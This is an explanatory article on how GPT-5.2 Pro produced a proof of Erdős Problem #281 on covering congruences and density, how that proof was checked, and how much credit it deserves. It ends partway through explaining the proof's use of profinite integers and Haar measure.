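# GPT-5.2 Pro and Erdős Problem #281: The Proof, How It Was Checked, and What It Counts As

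## What happened, and what a reader needs to know first

Erdős Problem #281 is a question in number theory about how much of the integers can lie outside a list of congruence classes, which are sets of integers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number. In January 2026 Neel Somani, a software engineer, obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro, an AI model available to OpenAI's paying customers. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, at first called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. A participant in the online discussion soon noticed that the answer follows quickly from two older results, one in a 1936 paper and one in a 1966 textbook, and Tao moved the problem to a different section of his public list of AI contributions. The model's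 proof is correct, and Tao judged it "rather different" from the older one.

### Erdős and his problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who worked mostly in number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite objects. He wrote more than 1,500 papers, and he posed many unsolved problems in them and in his letters. He offered prizes from his own money for solving some of these problems, from a token $10 or $25 up to thousands of dollars for the ones he thought important or hard.

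Nobody, including Erdős, filtered his problems for difficulty. Some came with a prize and drew decades of work, while others he wrote down once and nobody followed up. Problem #90, the unit distance problem of 1946, is among the famous ones. Problem #1089 drew much less attention. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its answer was already in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they had settled a question of Erdős's. So when an AI is said to have solved an Erdős problem, a reader needs to know which one to judge the achievement.

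Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, had trouble keeping track of which Erdős problems were still open. In early 2023 he began a list for his own use and put it online as erdosproblems.com, with a couple of hundred problems and code written by ChatGPT (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, counted 1,105 problems on the site at the end of October 2025, 685 of them open. By 17 October 2026 there were 1,221, 576 of them resolved, according to Willems in *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

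On this site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. Bloom warns visitors not to assume that a problem listed as open is unsolved, and advises them to search the literature before putting serious effort into it. He also rewords problems when he finds Erdős's phrasing hard to follow, which makes the list far more readable but can change a problem's meaning.

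In August 2025 Bloom added a discussion thread for each problem, and the site changed from a catalogue into a place where people post solutions and others look for errors in them. The exchange over Problem #1102 that autumn shows this process at its best. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and had nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier, posted an argument. Tao replied the same day that he had found a flaw, but after some back and forth van Doorn convinced him that the argument was correct.

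People discuss AI results in the same threads. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem #333. He believed it was the first time a language model working alone had solved a problem that no human had. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had answered the question himself. Barreto and his friend Liam Price kept working, and by 4 January 2026 they had a GPT-5.2 Pro solution to Problem #728 for which nobody could find an earlier equivalent. By then or very soon after, Tao had enough such cases to need a community wiki to record and classify them.

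### GPT-5.2 Pro

OpenAI released the GPT-5.2 series on 11 December 2025 in three versions, Instant, Thinking and Pro, offering them first to paying ChatGPT subscribers (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025). Pro is a reasoning model, which means it generates a long stretch of intermediate working before it answers and can try an approach, drop it and start again. OpenAI built it for hard problems and warns developers that some requests take several minutes. A single answer, including the working, can run to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Developers pay $21 per million input tokens, twelve times the price of ordinary GPT-5.2.

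OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Pro* page lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025. Papers from 1936 and books from 1966 were published well before that date, but this doesn't establish that the model ever saw any particular one of them.

GPT-5.2 Pro is an old model by the standards of late 2026. In the spring, Price, an amateur, got a solution to a better-known Erdős problem from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, apparently by a method new to problems of that kind (Scientific American, *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*). On 20 May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended that proof without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. GPT-5.2 Pro proved Problem #281 earlier, when it was still news that a model could complete a proof of this kind without a mistake.

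AI models still solve few of the hardest Erdős problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) picked 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI models $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four scored 0%.

### Remainders and density

Dividing an integer by 5 leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The integers that leave remainder 2 are …, −8, −3, 2, 7, 12, 17, …, and they form the congruence class 2 (mod 5). In general, the class a (mod n) contains every integer that leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n, and n is called the modulus. So 7 (mod 5) is the same class as 2 (mod 5), and 0 (mod n) is the set of multiples of n.

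A handful of classes with different moduli can take in every integer there is. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering system; Adenwalla (2026) uses the term in settling part of another question on Bloom's site. A small example is

1 (mod 2), 1 (mod 3), 2 (mod 4), 0 (mod 6), 8 (mod 12).

You can verify it by finding a class for each number from 0 to 11. That is enough because 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 all divide 12, so the pattern repeats every 12 steps. Without the last class, one in every twelve integers (8, 20, 32 and so on) is not covered.

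Natural density gives "one in every twelve" an exact meaning. A set's natural density is the limit, if it exists, of the share of integers from 1 to N that belong to the set as N grows. For 2 (mod 5), the share is 3 out of the first 12, 20 out of the first 100 and 200 out of the first 1,000, and the limit is 1/5. Similarly, every class modulo n has density 1/n.

An infinite set of whole numbers can have density zero. There are infinitely many perfect squares, for example, but only 10 up to 100, 100 up to 10,000 and 1,000 up to a million, so their share falls from a tenth to a hundredth to a thousandth and tends to 0.

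If a set depends on finitely many moduli, its pattern repeats, so its density exists. With infinitely many moduli, the pattern may not repeat, and the share of integers in the set may never settle. A simple example of a share that never settles, though one that doesn't involve remainders, is the set of positive integers whose first digit is 1. Up to 999 there are 111 of them, a share of exactly 1/9. Every integer from 1,000 to 1,999 belongs to the set, so by 1,999 the share has risen to 1,111 out of 1,999, or about 0.556. No integer from 2,000 to 9,999 belongs, so by 9,999 the share has fallen back to 1/9. The share keeps rising and falling this way forever, so the set has no natural density.

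It does have an upper density, 5/9, and a lower density, 1/9. The upper density is the largest value that the share keeps coming arbitrarily close to, however far out one looks (the limsup of the share). The lower density is the smallest such value (the liminf). When the two are equal, their common value is the natural density.

The answer to a problem may depend on which kind of density is meant. Problem #741 uses the word "density" without specifying the kind. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a Google DeepMind agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version with lower density is still open.

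### What a Lean check is

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in such a way that a computer can check every step. Here is a complete theorem in it, with its proof:

`example (n : Nat) (h : n % 4 = 2) : n % 2 = 0 := by omega`

In English, the statement means that if a natural number n leaves remainder 2 on division by 4, then it leaves remainder 0 on division by 2. The part after `:=` is the proof. The word `omega` calls a routine that works out simple facts of integer arithmetic and assembles a detailed proof from them. Lean's kernel, a small core program, then checks the detailed proof and accepts it only if each step follows by the rules of logic from a few fixed axioms. Changing the first 2 to a 3 makes the check fail because the statement is then false. For example, 7 leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 but is odd.

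A research proof may run to thousands of lines, but the principle is the same. The author can use theorems from Mathlib, a large shared library that the kernel has already checked. Authors can still cheat or make mistakes. For instance, the word `sorry` lets them leave a gap in a proof, but it adds an extra axiom that any careful checker will spot. For their own test, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use a program that compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and reruns the whole proof through the kernel.

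A successful Lean check makes it almost certain that the statement, exactly as written in Lean, is true given the axioms. A person still has to judge whether that statement says the same as the English problem. Counts of "Lean problems" also need care for this reason, since anybody can write a statement in Lean without having any idea how to prove it. The database behind Bloom's site can list a Lean solution before a human has reviewed it. In October 2026 it recorded Lean solutions for 318 problems, and Willems notes that five of these still had the status "unresolved".

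### What a claim of this kind has to pass

Anyone who posts a chatbot's proof of an Erdős problem faces five questions. Is the statement the one Erdős intended? Is the proof correct? Is it new? How much did the human add? How many other attempts failed? The answers are largely independent of one another.

Misreadings are surprisingly common. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent that uses Google's Gemini model, on the 700 problems then open on Bloom's site. Human graders found 63 of its answers technically correct, but 50 of those answered a version of the question that Erdős can't have meant, often one with a trivial solution. Sometimes Erdős's own wording was at fault. For example, the site had copied Problem #75 accurately from one of his papers, but the formulation in the paper was flawed.

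Mathematicians' best tools are for checking correctness. A Lean check settles whether a proof is correct for the statement as written. Without one, somebody competent has to read the proof. Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about people posting papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read, after an AI has written the proof, checked it and typed it up.

The Gemini team had more trouble establishing that solutions were new than that they were correct. They once counted nine new solutions by their agent but ended with five, because they found the others in the literature, not because the mathematics was wrong. Even an honest search can't rule out that a model reproduced an argument from its training data without attribution, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". A Lean check can't detect this either, since a borrowed proof passes as easily as an original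 one.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how much a person contributed to a proof produced with AI. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to word their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. This wording offered encouragement more than mathematical help. But a prompt can also contain the key idea, and readers can't tell whether it did unless the person publishes the conversation.

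"Successes are announced and failures are not," Tao said in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator. Readers of a discussion thread can't tell whether a proof came on the first try or after a thousand failures on other problems, though a first-try success would be a stronger reason to expect the model to solve the next problem.

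## Reading the problem: what #281 asks

Problem #281 comes from Erdős's 1980 monograph with Ronald Graham, an American mathematician and frequent collaborator. Zentralblatt MATH's *Publications of (and about) Paul Erdös* lists it as a 128-page survey of open problems, with chapters on van der Waerden's theorem, covering congruences and unit fractions. The two had previewed the book in a paper with the same main title, *Old and New Problems and Results in Combinatorial Number Theory*. There they explained that they were keeping mostly to problems they had worked on themselves and would almost never give proofs. They hoped that not many of the problems would prove disappointingly simple.

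The problem starts with an infinite list of moduli n_1 < n_2 < n_3 < …, all greater than 1. A residue choice picks one congruence class a_i (mod n_i) for each modulus. The uncovered set is the set of integers in none of the chosen classes. At stage k only the first k classes count, so the uncovered set can only shrink as k grows.

In these terms, the question on Bloom's site in January 2026 was this:

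> Suppose every residue choice leaves an uncovered set of density 0. For each ε > 0, is there then a stage k at which every residue choice leaves an uncovered set of density less than ε?

Gérald Tenenbaum, a number theorist who had worked with Erdős, later suspected that somebody had altered the wording along the way.

Density causes less trouble here than in Problem #741. At stage k the density always exists, because only finitely many moduli are involved. As Adenwalla notes, if D is the least common multiple of these moduli and the classes cover m of the D possible remainders on division by D, they cover a share m/D of the integers. The uncovered density is therefore 1 − m/D. The final uncovered set may not have a density, but the hypothesis only requires density 0, and a set has natural density 0 exactly when it has upper density 0. Using lower density instead would weaken the hypothesis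 and so make the statement harder to prove.

### One k for every choice

The hypothesis and the conclusion look alike, and it's easy to read one as the other.

| | Hypothesis | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | any infinite residue choice | any number ε > 0 |
| Classes that count | all of them | the first k, with the same k for every residue choice |
| Density of the uncovered set | 0 | less than ε |

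The problem can be pictured as a game in which an opponent picks the classes and tries to leave as many integers uncovered as possible. Under the hypothesis, the uncovered integers always have density 0 once the opponent has picked all the infinitely many classes. To establish the conclusion for a given ε, you have to choose k before the opponent picks anything and guarantee that the density left uncovered by the first k classes will be below ε, whatever the opponent picks.

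Erdős and Graham asked whether the hypothesis implies the conclusion. The converse has a short proof. Any integer that lies in none of the classes also lies in none of the first k, so the set of integers left uncovered by all the classes has upper density less than ε. This holds for every ε, so the density is 0.

This distinction resembles the one in analysis between pointwise and uniform convergence. Each residue choice gives a sequence of uncovered densities at stages 1, 2, 3 and so on. If every such sequence tends to 0, the convergence is pointwise, and some choices may need a much larger k than others to get below a given ε. The convergence is uniform if, for every ε, a single k gets all of them below ε.

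Powers of numbers less than 1 show how pointwise convergence can fail to be uniform. The value of 0.9^k first drops below 0.2 at k = 16, 0.99^k at k = 161, and 0.999^k at k = 1,609. For every x between 0 and 1, x^k eventually drops below 0.2, but no single k works for every x, because numbers close enough to 1 always need a larger k.

The conclusion of #281 is uniform convergence. The hypothesis resembles pointwise convergence, but it concerns the density of the set that remains after removing infinitely many classes, not the limit of the densities at the finite stages. A proof must therefore get from the hypothesis to pointwise convergence, and then from pointwise to uniform convergence. The second step is a standard compactness argument, but the first is more delicate, as an example with powers of 4 will show.

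Erdős often asked for this sort of uniformity. In *Problems and Results in Number Theory* he wrote that one kind of sieve problem had repeatedly blocked his work. A sieve removes integers one congruence class at a time and counts those that remain. In his example, the sieve removes k classes modulo each prime in a set of primes below n whose reciprocals add up to more than c. He wanted a k, depending only on c and ε, that leaves fewer than εn of the integers up to n for every choice of primes and classes.

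### The primes as moduli

The prime numbers make a good test case. With only the moduli 2 and 3, the pattern of surviving integers repeats every 6 steps. The zero choice, in which every a_i is 0, leaves the integers that are 1 or 5 (mod 6). Choosing 0 (mod 2) and 1 (mod 3) instead leaves those that are 3 or 5 (mod 6). Both choices leave two of every six integers, though not the same two.

This is no accident. By the Chinese remainder theorem, if two moduli have no common factor above 1, each pair of remainders occurs exactly once per cycle. A class mod 3 therefore removes exactly a third of what a class mod 2 has left, whichever two classes they are. The same holds for any list of pairwise coprime moduli, meaning that no two of them share a factor above 1. At stage k, every residue choice leaves the density

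(1 − 1/n_1)(1 − 1/n_2) … (1 − 1/n_k).

For the primes the product begins like this:

| Stage k | Prime added | Uncovered density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5000 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3333 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.2667 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.2286 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.2078 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.1918 |

So if ε is 0.2, k = 6 works and k = 5 doesn't. An ε of 0.1 needs 55 primes, up to 257. By a theorem of Mertens, the product over the primes up to x is about 0.56 divided by the natural logarithm of x, so an ε of 0.01 needs all the primes up to roughly 2 × 10^24. No computer could list that many primes, but the problem only requires that k exists.

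The product tends to 0 because the reciprocals of the primes, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, add up to infinity. For coprime moduli in general, the product tends to 0 exactly when the sum of the 1/n_i is infinite. The hypothesis and the conclusion are therefore both true when the sum is infinite and both false when it is finite. This makes Problem #281 easy for coprime moduli, so any difficulty must come from moduli with common factors.

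### Moduli with common factors

Let the moduli be the even numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. Their reciprocals also add up to infinity, but now the result depends heavily on the residue choice. The zero choice never covers an odd number, so it leaves density 1/2 at every stage and at the end, and the hypothesis fails. Other residues can leave much less uncovered, even with only the moduli 2, 4 and 6. The classes 0 (mod 2), 1 (mod 4) and 3 (mod 6) leave only the integers that are 7 or 11 (mod 12), a sixth of the total.

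Common factors among the moduli aren't always a problem. If the moduli are all the integers from 2 upwards, they include the primes, and the classes for the composite moduli can only cover more integers. For ε = 0.2, k = 12 is enough, because the first twelve moduli, 2 to 13, include the six primes in the table.

A random residue class mod n misses any given integer with probability 1 − 1/n. The average uncovered density over all residue choices is therefore the product from the coprime case, even when the moduli share factors. *Sieving by Large Integers and Covering Systems of Congruences* (Filaseta, Ford and colleagues, 2005) shows that a typical residue choice also comes close to this product.

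The worst choice can leave far more uncovered than the average one. Filaseta and colleagues recall an early result of Erdős in which the moduli are all the integers from just above N up to N^(1+δ), where δ is small. An average residue choice leaves a density of about 1/N^δ, which tends to 0 as N grows. But if δ is small enough, the zero choice leaves a density as close to 1 as we like for all large N. An argument about typical choices therefore can't settle #281, since the conclusion has to hold for the worst one.

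### A warning from the powers of 4

Now let n_i = 4^i, so the moduli are 4, 16, 64 and so on. A class mod 4^i has density 1/4^i, and these densities add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. So whichever residues we choose, the classes for the first k moduli leave more than two thirds of the integers uncovered.

If the a_i run through all the integers in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on, the classes are 0 (mod 4), 1 (mod 16), −1 (mod 64), 2 (mod 256) and so on. The uncovered density is 0.75 after the first class, then 0.6875, about 0.672 and about 0.668, and it never goes below 2/3 after finitely many classes. But every integer is eventually covered, because each one appears in the list of a_i. The integer 5, for example, is in none of the first nine classes but is in the tenth, 5 (mod 1,048,576). The final uncovered set is therefore empty and has density 0.

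There's no contradiction, because the density at a given stage depends on the whole number line. By stage 21 the classes have covered every integer from −10 to 10, but more than two thirds of all integers are still uncovered, most of them far from zero. The gaps move further and further out. A simpler example is the set of integers greater than k. It has density 1 among the positive integers for each k, but no integer belongs to all of these sets. In general, if infinitely many sets each lie inside the one before, their densities do not determine the density of their intersection.

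For the powers of 4 and this residue choice, the density left in the end is 0, but the densities at the stages do not tend to 0. A proof of #281 therefore can't assume that a residue choice's densities at the stages tend to 0 just because that choice leaves density 0 in the end.

The powers of 4 are not a counterexample to #281, though, because the hypothesis requires *every* residue choice to leave density 0. Choosing residue 0 for every modulus leaves exactly 3/4 of the integers, since all multiples of 16, 64 and so on are already multiples of 4.

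The trick doesn't work with the zero choice because every positive multiple of n is at least n, whereas a class such as 5 (mod 1,048,576) can contain a small number. The integers from 1 to N include at most N/n multiples of n, and none if n is larger than N. So if the reciprocals of the moduli add up to less than 1, the zero choice leaves a positive density of integers uncovered. A slightly longer argument proves the same for any finite sum, so the hypothesis of #281 can hold only when the reciprocals add up to infinity.

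To prove #281 by contrapositive, suppose its conclusion fails, so that for some ε there is a residue choice at each stage that still leaves a set of density at least ε uncovered. We then have to find a single infinite residue choice whose final uncovered set doesn't have density 0. It needn't be any of the choices we started with, and given the example of the powers of 4, we shouldn't expect it to be.

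### Erdős's questions about covering congruences

Erdős came to covering congruences through a 1934 letter from Romanoff, who asked whether infinitely many odd numbers fail to be the sum of a prime and a power of 2. Erdős used covering systems to show that there is an infinite arithmetic progression of such odd numbers.

The idea is to choose an odd number x so that x − 2^k always has a small prime factor. If k is even, 2^k leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, so 3 divides x − 2^k whenever x also leaves remainder 1. If k is a multiple of 3, the same argument works with 7 in place of 3. Each class of exponents is assigned its own prime, and a covering system ensures that every exponent belongs to some class. An extra step rules out the case where x − 2^k is that small prime itself. Erdős needed a system without the modulus 6 because the only primes that divide 2^6 − 1 = 63 are 3 and 7, which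 are already used for the moduli 2 and 3.

In *On Some Problems in Number Theory*, Erdős called covering congruences "perhaps the most interesting new problem" he had raised. The famous minimum modulus problem asks whether a finite covering system with distinct moduli can have a smallest modulus as large as one likes. Erdős offered $1,000 for an answer. The record at that time was 20, in a system by Choi, and by 2018 it had reached 42, according to *Covering systems* (Balister, 2018). Hough proved in 2015 that the answer is no, because the smallest modulus is never more than 10^16. *On the Erdős Covering Problem* (Balister, Bollobás and colleagues, 2018) lowered that bound to 616,000. Whether the moduli can be distinct and all odd is still open.

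The minimum modulus problem is about the best residue choice, since a covering system needs only one choice that works. Erdős and Graham also conjectured that for moduli between N and a fixed multiple of N, even the best choice leaves at least some fixed positive density of the integers uncovered once N is large. Erdős offered $100 for this conjecture, and Filaseta and colleagues proved it. Problem #281, which got much less attention, is about the worst choice.

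Erdős and Graham also asked whether, for a finite list of moduli, the classes cover the fewest integers when all the a_i are equal (part of *Problem #278* on Bloom's site). Simpson showed in 1986 that they do, and the shorter proof of #281 depends on this. His result was not well known even among specialists. Filaseta and his four co-authors still posed it as a question in 2005.

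## Obtaining a proof: what Somani did and what the model did

Neel Somani is a programmer and a former quantitative researcher at Citadel, an American investment firm. He founded Eclipse, which *Mathematicians confirm that GPT-5.2 Pro solves Erdös problem* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) describes as a platform for scaling the Ethereum blockchain.

### One prompt and 41 minutes

Somani made public his ChatGPT conversation about #281, which contains only one message from him. According to readers who opened it, he pasted in the problem word for word, and GPT-5.2 Pro worked for 41 minutes and returned a complete proof.

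Bloom's site states #281 as a question, so the copied text doesn't give the answer, and it contains no hint about the method. If the readers' account is right, the model supplied all the mathematics, including the answer yes, the idea of using ergodic theory (the study of long-run averages) and the details. Somani chose the problem and the model and brought the result to people who could judge it.

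He posted the proof in the site's discussion thread for #281, asked others to verify it and pointed out a step he had doubts about. On social media he announced that he had solved the problem using only GPT-5.2 Pro, with "no prior solutions found". Some readers objected to the claim that *he* had solved it. One argued that someone who uses a calculator still works out which sums to do, but here the model had done that too. The objection seems fair if solving a problem means finding the argument. According to Hüseynzadə, Bloom's site more carefully credited Somani with providing the proof "using ChatGPT".

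### Problem #397, a week earlier

This was Somani's second Erdős problem. His first, #397, is about the central binomial coefficients, which begin 2, 6, 20, 70, 252, 924. The k-th, written C_k, is the number of ways to choose k things out of 2k. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways to write two equal products of these numbers without using any of them twice.

The answer is no. One pair of equal products is

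C_2 · C_6 · C_49 = C_3 · C_4 · C_50.

You can check this without working out C_49 or C_50, which have about 30 digits each. The ratio C_(k+1)/C_k is 4 − 2/(k+1), so C_50 is 3.96 times C_49. C_2 · C_6 = 6 · 924 = 5,544 is also exactly 3.96 times C_3 · C_4 = 20 · 70 = 1,400.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, a page in the company's collection of problems written in Lean, gives Somani's general formula. For every a ≥ 2,

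C_a · C_(2a+2) · C_c = C_(a+1) · C_(2a) · C_(c+1), where c = 8a² + 8a + 1.

The same check works here and needs only school algebra, though finding the formula takes some ingenuity. Dividing C_a · C_(2a+2) by C_(a+1) · C_(2a) gives 4 − 1/(2a+1)². This has to equal 4 − 2/(c+1), so c + 1 must be 2(2a+1)², which is 8a² + 8a + 2. The case a = 1 fails only because C_2 would then appear twice on the right.

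Press reports say that an earlier session of Somani's took 15 minutes. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* quotes a TechCrunch report in which he pasted a problem into ChatGPT over a weekend and came back 15 minutes later to a full solution. Çelebi (2026), in *OpenAI GPT 5.2 cracks Erdős math problem in 15 minutes*, identifies the problem as #397. It's easy to attach the figure to #281 by mistake, because Çelebi's article appeared on 19 January, the day Hüseynzadə reported the proof of #281. Harvey (2026), in *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem*, had already covered #397 on 12 January.

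During the #397 session, the model also found a 2013 answer on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, in which Noam Elkies of Harvard addressed a similar question. The model's solution was different from his. Elkies's construction also produces equal products, but according to Google DeepMind it isn't clear whether his argument gives infinitely many of them, although Bloom believes it can.

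The solution to #397 soon turned out to be less new than it looked. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia, the DeepMind agent, had found the same counterexample before Somani did. The two formulas are identical except that theirs uses k where his uses a + 1. Then somebody noticed that the problem was essentially the same as one on a 2012 test used to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In an online discussion of that test, one poster had called the problem "too easy". Feng and colleagues willingly gave up any claim to priority and concluded that solving an open Erdős problem can be almost trivial, depending on the problem.

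None of this counts against the proof of #281, which is a different problem. But Somani and anyone else who had followed #397 had good reason to treat "no prior solutions found" as provisional.

### One answer or many

Somani used a single prompt for #281, so it is easy to see who did what. Other successes took more than one message. GPT-5.2 Pro solved #728 after some initial feedback, according to The Decoder, so Tao described that solution as "more or less" autonomous.

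If you mainly want the theorem, there's little reason to stop after one answer, because the model can often repair a bad step once somebody points it out. But these follow-up messages can make it harder to decide how much of the work was the model's. Telling it that the fourth line doesn't follow gives away very little, while suggesting ergodic theory might give away most of the solution to #281.

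Another option is to rerun the same prompt from the start, which adds no human ideas. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how much the outcome can vary. Besides its main test, Epoch AI made extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using varying budgets and set-ups. Counting all attempts, the model solved problem #74 in all six attempts and #126 in all four, but #1 in only two of four, and #548 and #571 in one of three each. Someone who had tried #548 just once could easily have concluded that the model couldn't solve it.

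### Telling the model that nobody knows the answer

Barreto and Price, the two friends behind the solution to #728, started by giving the model problems in batches. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they made problems seem easier, which he described as "gaslighting" the model.

A reader posted one of Price's later prompts in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a discussion that pr337h4m opened. Price had given the prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro for #1196, a problem about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. He told the model not to search the internet, called the task a test of how well it could craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and asked for a full unconditional proof or disproof. After stating the problem, he reminded the model that the argument might need new ideas. The model worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds.

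Several parts of this wording have a plausible purpose. A test question normally has an answer, so the model may be less likely to give up. Asking for "proof or disproof" avoids pushing it towards the wrong answer. "Unconditional" rules out a proof that rests on an unproved conjecture. The ban on searching keeps the model from finding out that the problem is open or copying an answer from the web, but the model could still use answers it absorbed in training.

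A model that can't search, however, can't find out whether somebody has already solved the problem, which matters with Erdős problems. When Barreto posted his proof of #333, Aletheia had already worked on the problem for DeepMind. Feng and colleagues report that its answer went through the argument of Erdős's 1977 paper with Donald Newman and cited the paper in its last line. After his mistake, which he said was his second of this kind, Barreto asked the site's members to put "greater focus on literature search" for problems listed as open.

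Telling the model that a problem is open also has advantages. It encourages the model to look for earlier work and report partial progress, and it makes "I could not solve this" an acceptable answer. A prompt that implies a solution exists may make the model more likely to skip over a gap in its argument. It is hard to say how much the wording matters, because Barreto and Price describe their experience, not a controlled comparison. If Somani's prompt for #281 was only the text of the problem, it did not indicate whether the problem was open or easy.

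One could also have the model write a proof without web access, then ask a separate copy with web access whether the result is already known. This keeps the advantages of Price's prompt without leaving the literature search entirely to people.

### Asking a fresh copy to find the mistakes

Price told Quanta Magazine that he usually gives a proposed solution to a new instance of the chatbot, which hasn't seen the earlier conversation, and asks it to check the work. He repeats this until he has something that looks workable. AI companies build software that automates this process.

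A fresh instance has an advantage over the conversation that produced the proof because it is given only the finished argument, without the abandoned attempts or the reasons that made each step seem natural. The check also takes little effort, and someone like Price, who says he can't verify such proofs himself, can use it to discard bad answers before taking up a mathematician's time.

But a proof that passes may still be wrong. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that language models miss many errors and also flag some that don't exist. False alarms matter because a model told to fix a correct step may replace it with an incorrect one. The dedicated checking component in Feng and colleagues' Aletheia passed 212 of 700 answers as potentially correct. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally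 flawed.

Something similar happened with #281. One reader gave Somani's prompt to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and got a proof in much less than 41 minutes. The reader then asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to compare it with GPT-5.2 Pro's proof, and Opus wrongly answered that the two were equivalent. DeepSeek's proof relied on the false assumption that if the uncovered densities at the finite stages stay above ε, the final uncovered set must have density at least ε. The example with the powers of 4 is a counterexample. Other readers found the error by constructing a similar one.

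### What nobody outside can tell

Somani's shared conversation covers one successful run. It's not publicly known how many other Erdős problems he gave to GPT-5.2 Pro that January, or whether he tried #281 more than once. His stated aim, in the TechCrunch report that Slashdot quoted, was "to establish a baseline" for when language models can solve open problems and where they struggle, and that requires counting failed attempts as well as successes.

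Even a complete list of Somani's attempts would leave out everyone else's. Anyone can try these problems, so Epoch AI doesn't expect a full account of who has tried which ones, with which models and at what cost. Without that record, one success doesn't show how often the model would succeed. Suppose GPT-5.2 Pro could prove #281 in only one run out of ten. If ten people each tried it once, independently, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them got a proof. That person could truthfully report a correct proof from a single prompt, as could someone using a model that succeeded every time.

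Repeating the run would help to tell these cases apart. DeepSeek's failure doesn't, since it is a different model. The best test would be to give GPT-5.2 Pro the same prompt perhaps 20 times, with web access off because the proof is now online, and have someone competent grade every answer. The model's training data shouldn't contain the proof, since its knowledge cutoff came more than four months before Somani posted it. Newer models don't offer such a clean test, because their training data may include the solution.

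## The model's proof, step by step

If the moduli are the powers of 4, the classes can together cover every integer, even though any finite number of them leaves more than two thirds of the integers uncovered. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof avoids this problem by adding new points to the integers. In the larger space, two thirds of the points remain uncovered even after infinitely many classes, and a shift can move these points back onto ordinary integers.

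Okonkwo, in *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture*, lists the profinite integers, Haar measure, a pointwise ergodic theorem and a compactness argument as the main ingredients. All four are standard in graduate courses, and most of the work for this problem involves remainders.

### Profinite integers

An ordinary integer has a remainder for every modulus. For example, dividing 23 by 2, 3, 4 and 6 leaves remainders of 1, 2, 3 and 5, respectively. These remainders must be consistent. Any number that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 6 must be odd and must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

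A profinite integer is a list of remainders, one for every modulus, such that whenever m divides n, dividing the remainder for n by m leaves the remainder for m. Every ordinary integer gives such a list, but there are many others. One of them has remainder 0 for every power of 2 and remainder 1 for every odd modulus greater than 1. The Chinese remainder theorem determines the other remainders, such as 4 (mod 6), 6 (mod 10) and 4 (mod 12). No ordinary integer has all these remainders, because only 0 is divisible by every power of 2, and 0 doesn't leave remainder 1 when divided by 3.

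Ordinary integers can still match this list up to any modulus you choose. The number 16 has the right remainders for the moduli 2 to 6 but not for 7, while 1,576 has the right remainders for every modulus up to 10. In general, any finite part of a profinite integer matches some ordinary integer.

You add and subtract profinite integers one remainder at a time. For instance, adding 1 raises every remainder by one, except that a remainder of n − 1 for the modulus n becomes 0. The class a (mod n) now means all profinite integers whose remainder for n is a, so it contains its old members and many new ones.

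The proof of #281 doesn't need all these remainders. *Problem 281* involves only the moduli n_1, n_2, n_3 and so on, so lists of remainders for those would be enough. *Dynamics of B-free sets* (2017) uses a smaller space of this kind to study the integers that are not multiples of any number in a given set. These are the integers left uncovered when every chosen remainder is zero.

### Haar measure

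Haar measure gives sets of profinite integers a size between 0 and 1. The whole space has size 1, and shifting a set by any fixed profinite integer doesn't change its size. The n congruence classes mod n are shifts of one another and together fill the space, so each has size 1/n, the same as its density among the ordinary integers.

Congruence conditions on profinite integers combine as they do for ordinary integers. A profinite integer that is both 1 (mod 4) and 3 (mod 6) is 9 (mod 12), so these two classes overlap in a set of measure 1/12. *Tautness for sets of multiples and applications to B-free dynamics* (2018) gives the general rule that fixing compatible remainders for finitely many moduli leaves a set of measure 1 divided by the least common multiple of the moduli.

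When no two sets in an infinite sequence overlap, the measure of their union is the sum of their measures. Density lacks this property, since each single integer has density 0 but the set of all integers has density 1.

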